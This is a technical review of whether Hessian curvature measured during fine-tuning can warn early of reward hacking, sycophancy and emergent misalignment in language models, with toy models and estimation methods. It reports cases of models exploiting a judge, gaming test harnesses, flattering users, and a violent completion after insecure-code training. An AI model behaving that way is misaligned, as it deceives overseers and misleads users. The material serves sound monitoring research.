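# Can loss curvature during fine-tuning give early warning of misaligned behaviour?

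## Curvature, fine-tuning and the early-warning claim

Loss curvature describes how quickly the slope of the training objective changes as a neural network's parameters move. Researchers mostly use it to explain why some training runs stay stable and others do not. A newer idea is to use it to warn of misaligned behaviour during fine-tuning, in which developers train a language model further on a smaller, more targeted dataset after its initial training on a large body of text. Some fine-tuning runs leave the model cheating on its tasks, flattering its users or giving harmful answers on subjects that the fine-tuning data never covered. If curvature changed in a recognisable way before such behaviour appeared, a developer could stop the run, or at least examine it more closely.

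### Loss, gradient and Hessian

A network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large language model has billions of them. The loss L is a number that measures how badly the network performs with its current parameters. The gradient lists the slope of L with respect to each parameter. Gradient descent, the simplest training method, repeatedly subtracts η times the gradient from the parameters, where η is a small number called the learning rate. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of L. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope in parameter i changes as parameter j changes.

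For two parameters, x and y, and the loss L = (10x² − y²)/2, the gradient is (10x, −y) and the Hessian H has 10 and −1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. An eigenvector of H is a direction that H scales or reverses without turning, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Here the x axis has eigenvalue 10 and the y axis has eigenvalue −1. The curvature along any unit direction v is v'Hv, a weighted average of the two eigenvalues. Along the diagonal between the axes, it is 4.5.

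Each step of gradient descent multiplies x by (1 − 10η) and y by (1 + η). With η = 0.05, x halves at every step. With η = 0.25, the factor is −1.5, so x overshoots the bottom of the valley and lands further away each time. x diverges when η exceeds 0.2, which is 2 divided by the eigenvalue 10. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is called the sharpness, and the same limit applies roughly to real networks. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) describes how, when the learning rate is above about 2/sharpness, plain gradient descent increases the loss and leaves its local basin, until it reaches a flatter region.

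The eigenvalue −1 means that the loss bends downward along y. The origin is a saddle point, because the gradient there is zero and the loss rises along x and falls along y. Suppose a run starts at x = 1, y = 0.001 with η = 0.05. Within ten steps the loss falls from 5 to almost exactly zero, and it stays within 0.01 of zero until just after step 100. By step 142 it has dropped to about −0.5. The loss alone shows a long flat stretch and then a sudden fall, while the negative eigenvalue shows from the first step that the loss can fall further along y. But H is the same at every point of this toy landscape, so the curvature does not change when the run leaves the saddle. In a real network H varies with the parameters, and *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes its usual spectrum as a few large eigenvalues and a great many near zero.

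### How developers fine-tune a model

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies prompts together with responses to imitate. The loss is the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word) in those responses. Many developers use low-rank adapters (LoRA) instead of adjusting the whole model. LoRA keeps the original weight matrices fixed and trains a small correction to each one, formed by multiplying two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-32 adapter trains about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) used adapters of this rank, and one pass over 5,400 code examples took only 43 optimization steps. A Hessian taken over the adapter's parameters describes the loss curvature in only some of the directions in which the full model's weights could change.

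Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores instead of example answers. The model writes its own responses, and training raises the probability of those that score well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, a second network that developers train on pairs of responses in which human raters picked the better one. The objective is usually the expected score minus a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's output distribution has moved from that of the starting model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the score comes from a check, such as running unit tests on code or comparing a mathematical answer with the known one. Sometimes another language model acts as judge.

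All of these scores are proxy rewards. The true reward is the outcome the designers wanted, which they cannot compute during training. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, which uses a fixed dataset, reinforcement learning trains on responses that change as the model changes, and this difference matters for curvature.

### Three behaviours

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that leave the true reward unchanged or lower it. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a larger language model as judge. Although the judge had the correct answers, the trained model learned to exploit it, and the true reward collapsed. In coding tasks, models usually target the test harness, the program that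 runs the tests and reports whether the code passed.

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, about a week after release. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* reported that the chatbot had reassured even people who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the problem to giving too much weight to short-term feedback. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains more generally that, under light optimization, sycophancy rises if the reward model scores agreeing with a user's false belief higher, on average, than correcting it. On that account, sycophancy is often a form of reward hacking, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large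 Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) classifies it as one.

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task. Schreiber and Goldstein trained one copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 on secure code and another on code with security holes, then asked both to complete the sentence "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The copy trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship". The other described tracking the person down with a gun and making them beg for their life, though nothing in the code concerned betrayal or violence. By definition, emergent misalignment extends to subjects unrelated to the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) argues that a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice therefore does not qualify merely by giving more of it.

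The behaviours therefore relate differently to the training objective. Reward hacking raises the quantity that training optimizes, but the loss on insecure code has no term for the violent completion above. A curvature monitor for emergent misalignment would have to use the curvature of that loss to detect behaviour the loss does not measure.

### Why curvature might change first

The hope for early warning rests on the idea that a model learns a new behaviour by moving from one region of parameter space to another. The loss landscape between the two regions may have a different shape from the landscape inside either, so measuring its shape could detect the move while the outputs still look ordinary. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023) bases a research programme on this idea, with the aim of detecting transitions during training and,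 ideally, aborting a run when a dangerous one begins. Daniel Murfet, one of its four authors, remarked in the discussion of the post that training and test performance are "lagging indicators" of such transitions, though he did not know whether geometric measures would catch a structure as it starts to form. The post also lists ways the programme could fail. Important structures might mostly form gradually, with no transition to detect, or transitions might be so constant that nobody could sort the important ones from the rest.

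There is some direct support for separate solutions in emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) found that a model can learn a harmful task narrowly, without becoming harmful elsewhere, if training includes a KL term. The broadly misaligned solution reaches a lower loss and is more robust to perturbation than the narrow one. However, comparing these end points doesn't show how training reaches them. If the path from ordinary behaviour to broad misalignment is smooth, a model could become misaligned without any distinct change in curvature.

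Springer and colleagues reach a similar hope through an argument that doesn't need a second solution. Suppose safe behaviour depends on a small set of directions in parameter space, and the first gradient g of some harmless fine-tuning task has almost no component along them. When steps are very small, the parameters move with velocity −g, and differentiating again gives an acceleration of Hg, where H is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss. If Hg points partly along the sensitive directions, training curves into them even though it started nearly perpendicular to them. (This can't happen in the two-parameter example, because the Hessian's off-diagonal entries are zero.) The drift along these directions then grows at least as fast as t², where t is training time. Damage to the safe behaviour is quadratic in the drift, so it grows at least as fast as t⁴, and at that rate doubling the length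 of the run multiplies the damage by sixteen.

Fourth-power growth produces little visible change at first, then a failure that appears sudden. But the proof covers only early training and assumes that the starting model is already optimal for the safe behaviour. It also attributes the danger to curvature that is present before fine-tuning begins. A developer who accepted the theory would therefore measure that curvature before the run instead of waiting for it to change.

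### Four ways for the claim to fail

Two terms make the claim testable. The onset of a behaviour is the first training step at which it passes a stated threshold and stays past it, and the lead time is the number of steps from the alarm to the onset. The early-warning claim then has four parts:

1. Curvature changes measurably during the run.
2. The change comes before the onset of the behaviour.
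3. The change is specific to misaligned behaviour, and does not accompany ordinary learning or a new learning rate just as often.
4. The resulting alarm beats cheaper signals.

Hessian statistics may not change measurably even when a network reorganises. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tracked two small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, through training using the local learning coefficient, which measures how much parameter volume near a solution has almost the same loss. Plateaus in this coefficient divided training into stages, most of which coincided with changes in the network's internal structure and outputs. In one of the two settings, where the network learned linear regression from examples in its input, Hessian statistics did not reveal the stage boundaries. The largest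 Hessian eigenvalues measure curvature in the steep directions, so they do not detect a reorganisation among the flat ones.

It is easiest to be misled about timing, because a signal can track a behaviour closely and still give no warning. The invented figures below show the share of responses that hack the reward at five checkpoints, alongside two possible signals.

| Training step | Responses that hack | Signal A | Signal B |
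|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 2 | 2 |
| 200 | 0% | 2 | 5 |
| 300 | 10% | 3 | 2 |
| 400 | 60% | 8 | 2 |
| 500 | 90% | 11 | 2 |

Signal A correlates perfectly with hacking. If the alarm sounds when a signal doubles, and onset means that half of all responses contain hacking, A triggers the alarm at step 400, the step of onset, so it gives no lead time. Signal B correlates with hacking at about −0.4 but would have given 200 steps of notice, provided its one jump was not chance. Ackermann and colleagues report something like signal A in their run with the mathematics judge, where the length of the gradient rose when hacking set in. This is a good reason to restrain the gradient during training, as they do, but it is not evidence that the gradient gives early warning.

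In small models, some curvature signals do appear before behaviour changes. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, studied grokking, the delayed jump from memorizing training examples to solving new ones. On two sequence tasks, a curvature measure called the commutator defect rose well before the jump. The measure compares the parameters after two mini-batch updates with the parameters after the same updates in the opposite order. But grokking is an improvement, and *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) reports that the defect also grows in runs that never generalize. A rise in the defect therefore indicates that the loss landscape is reorganising but doesn't predict the result.

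Specificity is even harder to achieve in fine-tuning. Kalra and colleagues show that sharpness closely follows the learning-rate schedule, and the learning rate changes during most runs whether or not anything goes wrong. Misalignment, however, may be rare. Only 2 of the 12 open models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on insecure code became emergently misaligned on both random seeds. A warning triggered in every run would have flagged both, but it would have been a false alarm for most of the other models. A curvature study also needs the control that Schreiber and Goldstein used. Because any fine-tuning can erode some alignment, they count a model as emergently misaligned only if it scores significantly worse than the same model trained on secure code.

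The obvious alternative that needs less compute is to test the behaviour itself. Schreiber and Goldstein saved a checkpoint every five steps and scored models on 240 prompts with three completions each, which requires no access to gradients. Reward hacking can even be predicted before a run begins. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) describes a simulator that tracks, for each training prompt, only the chance that a response is correct, hacks the reward or does neither, and learns from a few earlier runs how those chances change. The simulator was fitted on ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used to predict the median step at which half of a 4-billion-parameter model's responses would be hacks. Without using any training steps from the larger model's runs, it made that prediction with a relative error of 11.3%.

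Both alternatives require an existing test for the behaviour in question, and the simulator also needs reference runs from the same environment. The case for curvature is strongest where no such test exists. Even then, whoever builds the monitor must first set its threshold using runs where another test has shown when misaligned behaviour began.

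## Choosing which loss to measure

A model's curvature is the Hessian of a particular loss averaged over particular data, so it depends on both. A toy model with one prompt, two possible responses and one parameter θ shows how much the choice of loss matters. The model hacks the reward with probability h = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and otherwise answers honestly. The proxy reward is 1 for the hack and 0 for the honest answer, and the model starts at h = 1%. The table gives the curvature of four losses, which here is the second derivative with respect to θ.

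| Loss | h = 1% | h = 20% | h = 50% | h = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the hack, −log h | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Minus the expected reward, −h | −0.01 | −0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| KL divergence from the starting model | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.25 | −0.41 |
| Imitating the honest answer, −log(1 − h) | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

The rows are four losses that a monitor could use: the fine-tuning loss, the reinforcement-learning objective, the KL divergence from the starting model, and a loss on held-out examples of good behaviour. At a hack rate of 80%, the same model has negative curvature under the KL divergence and positive curvature under the other three. The fine-tuning loss and the held-out loss have identical curvature throughout, even though their slopes have opposite signs and training on the first makes hacking more common while training on the second makes it rarer.

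The curvature measured in large models also depends on which data the loss is computed on. Kalra and colleagues computed an update for a 7-billion-parameter model from a data mix that was mostly mathematical text. They then measured relative critical sharpness, a measure of the curvature of one loss along an update computed from another. It was about ten times as high for pre-training text as for the other tasks.

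### The fine-tuning loss

In supervised fine-tuning the prompts and responses stay fixed, so if the monitor always uses the same batch, any change in the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss comes from changes in the parameters. The optimizer also minimizes this loss directly, so its curvature is the right one for studying stability, but the loss contains no term for prompts outside the dataset.

The Hessian of this loss has two parts. Let f be the logits, the scores that the softmax function turns into token probabilities p, and let D be the matrix of derivatives of f with respect to the parameters. For a single token,

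H = D'(diag(p) − pp')D + Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ)∇²fₖ,

where yₖ is 1 for the token in the dataset and 0 for every other token. The term containing D is the Gauss-Newton part. It cannot have negative eigenvalues, because the loss is convex in the logits. Any negative eigenvalue of H therefore depends on the sum over k, which weights the curvature of the network's own logits by the prediction errors. Those errors shrink as the model fits its data, and the negative curvature tends to shrink with them. A monitor could easily mistake this ordinary effect of learning for a sign of something else.

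The Fisher information matrix is the average of ss', where s is the gradient of the log-probability of a response the model generates. For softmax outputs, it equals the Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian if both are computed on the same prompts and preceding tokens, so it has no negative eigenvalues either. Some software uses the dataset's responses instead of the model's own. This produces the "empirical Fisher", which in general equals neither the Fisher matrix nor the Hessian.

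Claims about negative curvature or saddle points need the full Hessian, because its Gauss-Newton part and the Fisher matrix can miss both. For example, suppose a two-parameter network has log-odds ab for the correct answer, so that the loss is log(1 + e^(−ab)). At a = b = 0 the gradient is zero and the Hessian has eigenvalues 0.5 and −0.5, so this is a saddle point, and the loss falls if a and b grow together. But the Gauss-Newton part and the Fisher matrix are both zero there, so a monitor built on either would report a flat landscape.

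### The Hessian of the expected reward

Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy π, which gives each response y to a prompt a probability π(y). The expected reward is J = Σ π(y)R(y), summed over all responses. With s = ∇log π, the gradient of a probability is ∇π = πs. Differentiating again gives ∇²π = π(ss' + ∇²log π), and weighting by the reward gives

∇²J = E[R(ss' + ∇²log π)].

The probabilities always sum to one, so their second derivatives sum to zero, which means that E[ss' + ∇²log π] = 0. Subtracting the same constant from every reward therefore leaves the Hessian unchanged. If that constant is the average reward, the remainder is the advantage A, which measures how much better a response scored than the model's average, and

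∇²J = E[A(ss' + ∇²log π)].

Training minimizes −J, so the Hessian of the loss is minus this matrix. *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Melo, Abate and Gal, 2025) derives a token-by-token version that holds the advantages and the distribution of preceding text fixed. This version omits the products between gradients of different tokens, which the whole-response formula includes because its s is a sum over all the tokens in the response.

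Advantages average zero, so some responses enter the Hessian with positive weight and others with negative weight. In *Flat-RLVR*, Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026) split the Hessian into a part containing ss' and a part containing ∇²log π. They argue that the second part cancels, to leading order, when the network is almost linear in its parameters, because all responses to a prompt then share the same ∇²log π and their advantages sum to zero. The remaining part is a sum of ss' matrices with weights of both signs, so it will usually have eigenvalues of both signs.

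This happens in healthy training. Suppose a model answers one prompt correctly 20% of the time and another 80% of the time, with a separate parameter for each. Its loss −J, averaged over the two prompts, has eigenvalues of about −0.05 and 0.05, even though the model is improving on both. *VERPO* (2026), which proposes a reinforcement-learning method for language models, describes the reward Hessian as generally indefinite, meaning it can have eigenvalues of either sign. The method uses a Fisher matrix instead, and the paper states that this is a modelling choice, not a mathematical identity. The substitution discards the advantages, and therefore all information about which responses the reward favours.

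The Hessian also changes because the average is taken over responses the model itself generates. In the toy model, the curvature of −J goes from −0.10 to 0.10 as the hack rate h rises from 20% to 80%, while the prompt, the reward and the network stay the same. Any rewarded response, whether a hack or a correct proof, produces this change of sign as it goes from rare to common. The curvature also gives no earlier warning than the hacks themselves, because it is close to −h when hacks are rare.

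The reward Hessian also carries no information about hacking when the model produces only honest and hacked responses and both earn full reward. Every advantage is then zero, so the Hessian is zero whatever the share of hacks.

Computing this matrix correctly depends on which expression the software differentiates. Reinforcement-learning code often obtains the gradient by differentiating A log π(y) on a batch of sampled responses. Differentiating that expression twice gives only A∇²log π and omits the ss' term, which is the entire Hessian in the toy model. Differentiating A π(y)/π_old(y) twice, where π_old is the policy that generated the batch, gives both terms.

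### Advantage normalization and clipping

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training on verifiable rewards, samples a group of responses to each prompt. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows that dividing by the standard deviation scales each prompt's gradient by 1/√V, where V is the variance of the reward on that prompt.

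If V stays frozen during differentiation, the Hessian scales by the same factor. At a hack rate of 1% in the toy model, √V is about 0.1, so the curvature goes from −0.01 to about −0.10 without any change in the model. Differentiating the normalized update, so that V varies with θ, gives half that value. A curvature figure from a GRPO run therefore means little unless its author states which convention applies.

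Sampling adds a further problem while a behaviour is rare. With groups of eight responses and a hack rate of 1%, about 92% of groups contain no hack. If responses without a hack all score the same, every response in those groups has zero advantage, and the groups contribute nothing to the estimate.

GRPO also limits how far one batch can change the policy. It multiplies each advantage by the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, and clips this product to a constant once the ratio has moved past a set limit in the favoured direction. Wang (2026), in *Group Orthogonalized Policy Optimization*, describes the resulting landscape as piecewise linear with plateaus, where the Hessian is zero on the plateau and undefined at its edge. That description treats the ratio as the variable. In parameter space, unclipped tokens still contribute curvature because the ratio is a nonlinear function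 of the parameters.

Repeated updates on one batch push more tokens onto the flat parts of the clipped loss, where they add no curvature. The measured curvature can therefore fall just because more tokens are clipped. Measuring on a fresh batch before its first update avoids this, because every token's probability ratio is then 1 and none is clipped.

### How reward variance limits the curvature

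Ge and colleagues also prove a limit on the size of the reward Hessian. For each prompt,

‖∇²J‖ ≤ 4X²V,

where ‖∇²J‖ is the largest absolute eigenvalue and X bounds the size of the features that describe the responses. The proof assumes that each prompt has exactly one correct response, that the reward is 1 for that response and 0 for all others, and that the policy is log-linear. In a log-linear policy each response has a fixed list of features, and its score is their weighted sum, with the parameters as weights. A real network changes its features during training.

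If the success probability is p, the variance V is p(1 − p). The bound holds because rewards affect the Hessian only through the product of each response's probability and its advantage. That product is p(1 − p) for the correct response and no larger in magnitude for any other. Adding the terms gives a constant of about 3.83, which Ge and colleagues round up to 4.

The result gives only an upper bound on curvature. Increasing p from 1% to 50% raises the bound about 25-fold, but the toy model has zero curvature at 50%, where its reward variance peaks. The objective must therefore be flat when reward variance is low, but it can be either flat or curved when variance is high.

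Ge and colleagues looked for a link between curvature and reward variance in actual training runs, using the diagonal of the Fisher matrix to approximate curvature. The two had a correlation of 0.41 within the same iteration, but they found no significant association between curvature at one step and variance at another. This supports a link within an iteration, though for the Fisher matrix rather than the Hessian, and gives no reason to expect that either quantity can be used to forecast the other.

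*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the connection to ordinary language-model policies, which generate one token at a time through a softmax. It shows that when reward variance is low, the gradient and higher derivatives of the objective all shrink towards zero. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as V^(−1/3), where V is now the average variance over the training prompts at the start. Cutting the variance a thousandfold raises this minimum time tenfold, other things being equal. The theorem assumes exact gradients and infinitesimally small steps, and its constant depends on how strongly the logits respond to the parameters.

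Their analysis also separates flatness from accuracy, meaning how often a reward model ranks two responses correctly. Accuracy affects whether increasing the proxy reward also increases the true reward, while reward variance affects how flat the objective is. A perfectly accurate reward model can produce a nearly flat objective, and an inaccurate one can produce a steep objective, so we can't tell from the proxy objective's curvature whether the true reward is rising. Curvature also depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward doubles the Hessian, so comparisons between reward models need a common scale.

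### The KL divergence from the starting model

The KL divergence, unlike the expected reward, does not depend on which responses earn high reward. At the starting point, the divergence and its gradient are zero, and its Hessian is the Fisher matrix F. The divergence is therefore about ½Δ'FΔ for a small parameter change Δ. Springer and colleagues base their theory of safety loss on a Fisher matrix.

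Melo and colleagues apply the same approximation to the policies just before and after an update. An update can greatly change what the model writes while barely changing the objective. Their estimate of the policy change was much larger in runs where the model later lost its ability to solve the problems than in stable runs. They warn that the corresponding estimate for the objective is harder to interpret because it depends on how the method computes and normalizes advantages.

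The divergence from the starting model is the loss to measure for slow drift, because many small updates can add up to a large change. But the Fisher matrix approximates the curvature of that divergence only near the start. When the toy model has gone from 1% to 80% hacks, the curvature of the divergence is −0.41, while the Fisher matrix is 0.16. The divergence also rises with any change in the outputs, including the intended change, and it reflects only the prompts the monitor uses to compute it.

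### Identical training curvature, different behaviour

The choice of prompts can matter more than the choice of loss. Suppose a model responds harmfully to a coding prompt with log-odds a + b, and to any other prompt with log-odds b. Then a controls a tendency specific to code, and b controls a general one. At the start, a = 0 and b = −3, so the model has a 4.7% chance of responding harmfully to any prompt.

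A developer fine-tunes a model with parameters a and b on harmful responses to coding prompts. The loss, log(1 + e^(−(a+b))), depends only on the sum a + b. One run trains only a and another trains only b, with the same learning rate. The loss has the same slope in a as in b, so the sum follows the same path in both runs. Both runs stop when the sum reaches 2.

| At the end of training | Run that trained a | Run that trained b |
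|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| Each of the four entries of the Hessian | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Harmful responses to coding prompts | 88% | 88% |
| Harmful responses to other prompts | 4.7% | 88% |

The match holds at every step, not only at the end. In both runs the sharpness rises from 0.09 to about 0.5 and then falls to 0.21. An alarm based on the training loss, its gradient or its Hessian over both parameters therefore could not distinguish the broadly harmful run from the narrow one. The KL divergence on coding prompts would also be identical.

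Real fine-tuning may be less symmetrical than in the example. Soligo and colleagues found that the broad solution had lower loss, and this could leave some trace in the training loss landscape. The example shows only that we cannot assume a monitor will have such a trace to detect.

### A loss on held-out behaviour

Prompts on other subjects separate the two runs clearly. With harmless responses as the target, the loss on those prompts is log(1 + e^b), which is 0.05 for the narrow run and 2.13 for the broad one. The curvature of this loss separates them less well, at 0.045 for the narrow run and 0.105 for the broad one. If b had continued to 3, the model would have given harmful responses to those prompts 95% of the time, and the curvature would have returned to exactly its starting value.

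A developer can measure a behavioural loss on held-out examples of safe refusals, or of answers that correct a user's false belief. A small weight update Δ changes this loss by about g'Δ + ½Δ'HΔ, where g and H are its gradient and Hessian. The slope term g'Δ needs only a gradient, so a monitor should compute it first. The Hessian term adds most when g'Δ is close to zero, as it is at the start of training in the theory of Springer and colleagues.

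If the loss is measured on fixed target responses, a model that starts refusing in different words will show a higher loss without behaving any worse. Comparing the log-probabilities of a safe and an unsafe response reduces this problem, but in a log-linear policy that difference is linear in the parameters, so its curvature is zero. Another option is to let the model write its own responses and score each one 1 if it is harmful and 0 if not. The formula for ∇²J then applies with that score in place of the reward. This requires a reliable classifier, and a developer who has one can also count the harmful responses directly.

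There is little direct evidence about behavioural losses. Kalra and colleagues define relative critical sharpness for any pair of losses, but they tested it on pre-training text, mathematics and general-knowledge questions, not on refusals or sycophancy.

### A rule for choosing

A loss is suitable for curvature measurements only if its value distinguishes a model known to misbehave from a matched model known not to, on the prompts where the misbehaviour appears. This comparison should come before any curvature measurement.

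For emergent misalignment, this criterion favours the loss on harmless responses about subjects unrelated to the fine-tuning data over the loss on insecure code. For sycophancy, it favours a loss measured on prompts in which the user states a false belief. For reward hacking, the proxy reward fails the criterion because it rises with honest improvement as well as with hacking, but hidden tests or a hack detector can provide a score that meets it. If nobody can specify the behaviour in advance, the KL divergence on a broad, fixed set of prompts can be used instead, but an alarm then shows only that the outputs are changing.

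Whichever loss passes, the monitor should use the same prompts throughout the run. It should also record the curvature of the training loss, so that readers can see when both curvatures change together. If the alarm depends on negative curvature, it must use the full Hessian.

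## Estimating curvature in a large model and what it costs

The Hessian H of a 7-billion-parameter model has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store. Most practical methods instead compute the Hessian-vector product Hv for a chosen vector v, without forming H. In the two-parameter example with eigenvalues 10 and −1, the unit vector v = (1, 1)/√2 gives Hv = (10, −1)/√2. The dot product of v and Hv is the curvature along v, which is 4.5.

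### Two ways to compute a Hessian-vector product

Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along v. Automatic differentiation, which training software already uses to compute gradients, can compute Hv directly. The software computes the gradient g, forms the number g'v while holding v constant, and differentiates that number. The result is exact apart from rounding. Podorozhny (2026), in *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall*, estimates that this takes about as much work as two gradient computations.

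The difficulty is attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens. Most training code runs it with FlashAttention, a GPU routine that avoids storing a number for every pair of tokens. Kalra and colleagues note that such routines typically have no second derivative, so this kind of Hessian-vector product fails. Ordinary attention has one but needs much more memory. *FlashBoB* (Givans, Crawshaw and Liu, 2026) reports that a single attention layer ran out of memory on an 80 GB GPU at 8,192 tokens. The paper's new routine computes the exact second derivative and handled 262,144 tokens on the same GPU. In complete models, it ran 1.6 to 3.8 times as fast as the best exact alternative.

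The other way is a central finite difference:

Hv ≈ (∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ − εv)) / 2ε.

The software computes the gradient at θ + εv and at θ − εv, where θ is the model's parameters and ε is a small number. This needs no second derivatives, so any code that can train the model can also do this. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, adapted the method to sharded training, in which each GPU holds only part of the model. Each GPU shifts its own part, so the method needs no large data transfers beyond those of ordinary training. One product takes two gradient passes, each a forward and a backward pass through the model, plus a little vector arithmetic.

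For a 0.6-billion-parameter model and a batch of 160 sequences, one product took 12.4 seconds on one GPU and 2.2 seconds on eight. For a 32-billion-parameter model and a batch of 64 sequences, one product took 9.4 seconds on eight GPUs, so 50 products would take about eight minutes. Granziol and Juarev also applied the method to an open-weight OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters.

### Numerical error and small negative eigenvalues

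A large ε picks up changes in the curvature itself, while a small ε magnifies the rounding errors in the two gradients. Granziol and Juarev bound the total error by roughly

ε²T/6 + uG/ε,

where T is the size of the gradient's third derivative along v, G is the length of the gradient and u is the relative rounding error of the number format. The best ε is proportional to the cube root of u. This gives errors of order 10⁻⁵ in fp32, the standard 32-bit format, and 10⁻² in bf16, a 16-bit format common in language-model training. Both figures come from the formula with T and G close to 1, and Granziol and Juarev did not check them against exact products.

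An error of size δ in Hv can shift an estimated eigenvalue by up to about δ, so the sign of any eigenvalue closer to zero than δ is uncertain. In the toy model of reward hacking, the reward loss had a curvature of −0.01 when 1% of responses were hacks. The magnitude of this curvature is a thousand times the fp32 error but no larger than the bf16 error, so a bf16 monitor could not distinguish the curvature from zero.

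The formula also leaves out rounding in the weights. Since v has length 1, a random v changes a typical weight in a 7-billion-parameter model by about ε/84,000, or roughly 10⁻⁸ when ε is 10⁻³. Near a weight of 0.02, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 10⁻⁴ apart, so almost every weight would round back to its old value and the computed product would be zero or noise. In fp32 the spacing is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, so the change is not rounded away. Finite differences therefore need fp32 weights in the forward pass as well as in storage.

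With a badly chosen ε, a monitor could report strong negative curvature where there is none. On Pythia-160M, a small open language model, Granziol and Juarev found clear outlying eigenvalues when ε was between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. At 10⁻⁵ and at 10⁻², the spectrum looked like that of a random symmetric matrix, which typically has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. The range that worked barely overlaps the 10⁻³ to 10⁻² recommended on theoretical grounds for fp32. Repeating one measurement with ε halved and doubled would show which eigenvalues move much and are worth discarding.

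### Power iteration

Power iteration starts with a random vector, multiplies it by H, rescales it to length 1 and repeats. Each multiplication scales the part of the vector along each eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue, so the part whose eigenvalue has the largest absolute value eventually dominates. In the two-parameter example, the part along y shrinks tenfold relative to the part along x at every step. After six steps it has shrunk by a relative factor of a million, and the method returns 10. More steps make this answer more precise but don't find the other eigenvalue, −1.

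Power iteration finds the eigenvalue of largest magnitude, so it can also return a negative eigenvalue when the largest positive one is wanted. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) rejected the method for this reason. Whether the negative or positive eigenvalue is larger in magnitude depends on the run. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured models of up to 787 million parameters, rescaling the Hessian to account for the Adam optimizer. After the initial learning-rate warm-up, the most negative eigenvalue was generally less than a tenth the size of the largest positive one. But *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) found negative eigenvalues of the rescaled Hessian in a 150-million-parameter model that were as large as the positive ones at a batch size of 64, and much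 larger at 1,024. At the larger batch size, power iteration would have returned a negative number as the "sharpness".

Shifting the spectrum lets power iteration find the most negative eigenvalue, but it can take many steps. In the example, subtracting 10 from both eigenvalues changes them from 10 and −1 to 0 and −11, which only requires subtracting 10v from each product Hv. Power iteration then finds −11, and adding 10 back gives −1. In a real network most eigenvalues lie near zero, so the shift moves them near −10, and the target, at −11, is only 10% larger in magnitude. Shrinking the rest of the vector a thousandfold relative to the target component takes about 73 steps. If the most negative eigenvalue is −0.1 instead of −1, it takes about 700.

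### Lanczos

The Lanczos algorithm finds both ends of the spectrum in one run. It multiplies a starting vector by H, removes the parts of the result that lie along earlier vectors, rescales what remains and repeats the process with the new vector. After m steps it has a small m × m matrix T, whose eigenvalues approximate the extreme eigenvalues of H. Starting from (1, 1)/√2 in the example, two steps give a T with 4.5 on the diagonal and 5.5 off it, and its eigenvalues are exactly 10 and −1.

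In exact arithmetic, the eigenvalues of T always lie between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of H, so a run that stops too early makes negative curvature look weaker than it is. Meterez and colleagues use a rule of thumb that m steps resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/m² of the largest. They halve m for a Hessian with eigenvalues of both signs, because Lanczos has to resolve both ends of the spectrum before it reaches the middle. With m halved, 50 steps resolve eigenvalues down to about 0.16% of the largest, and 10 steps only to about 4%.

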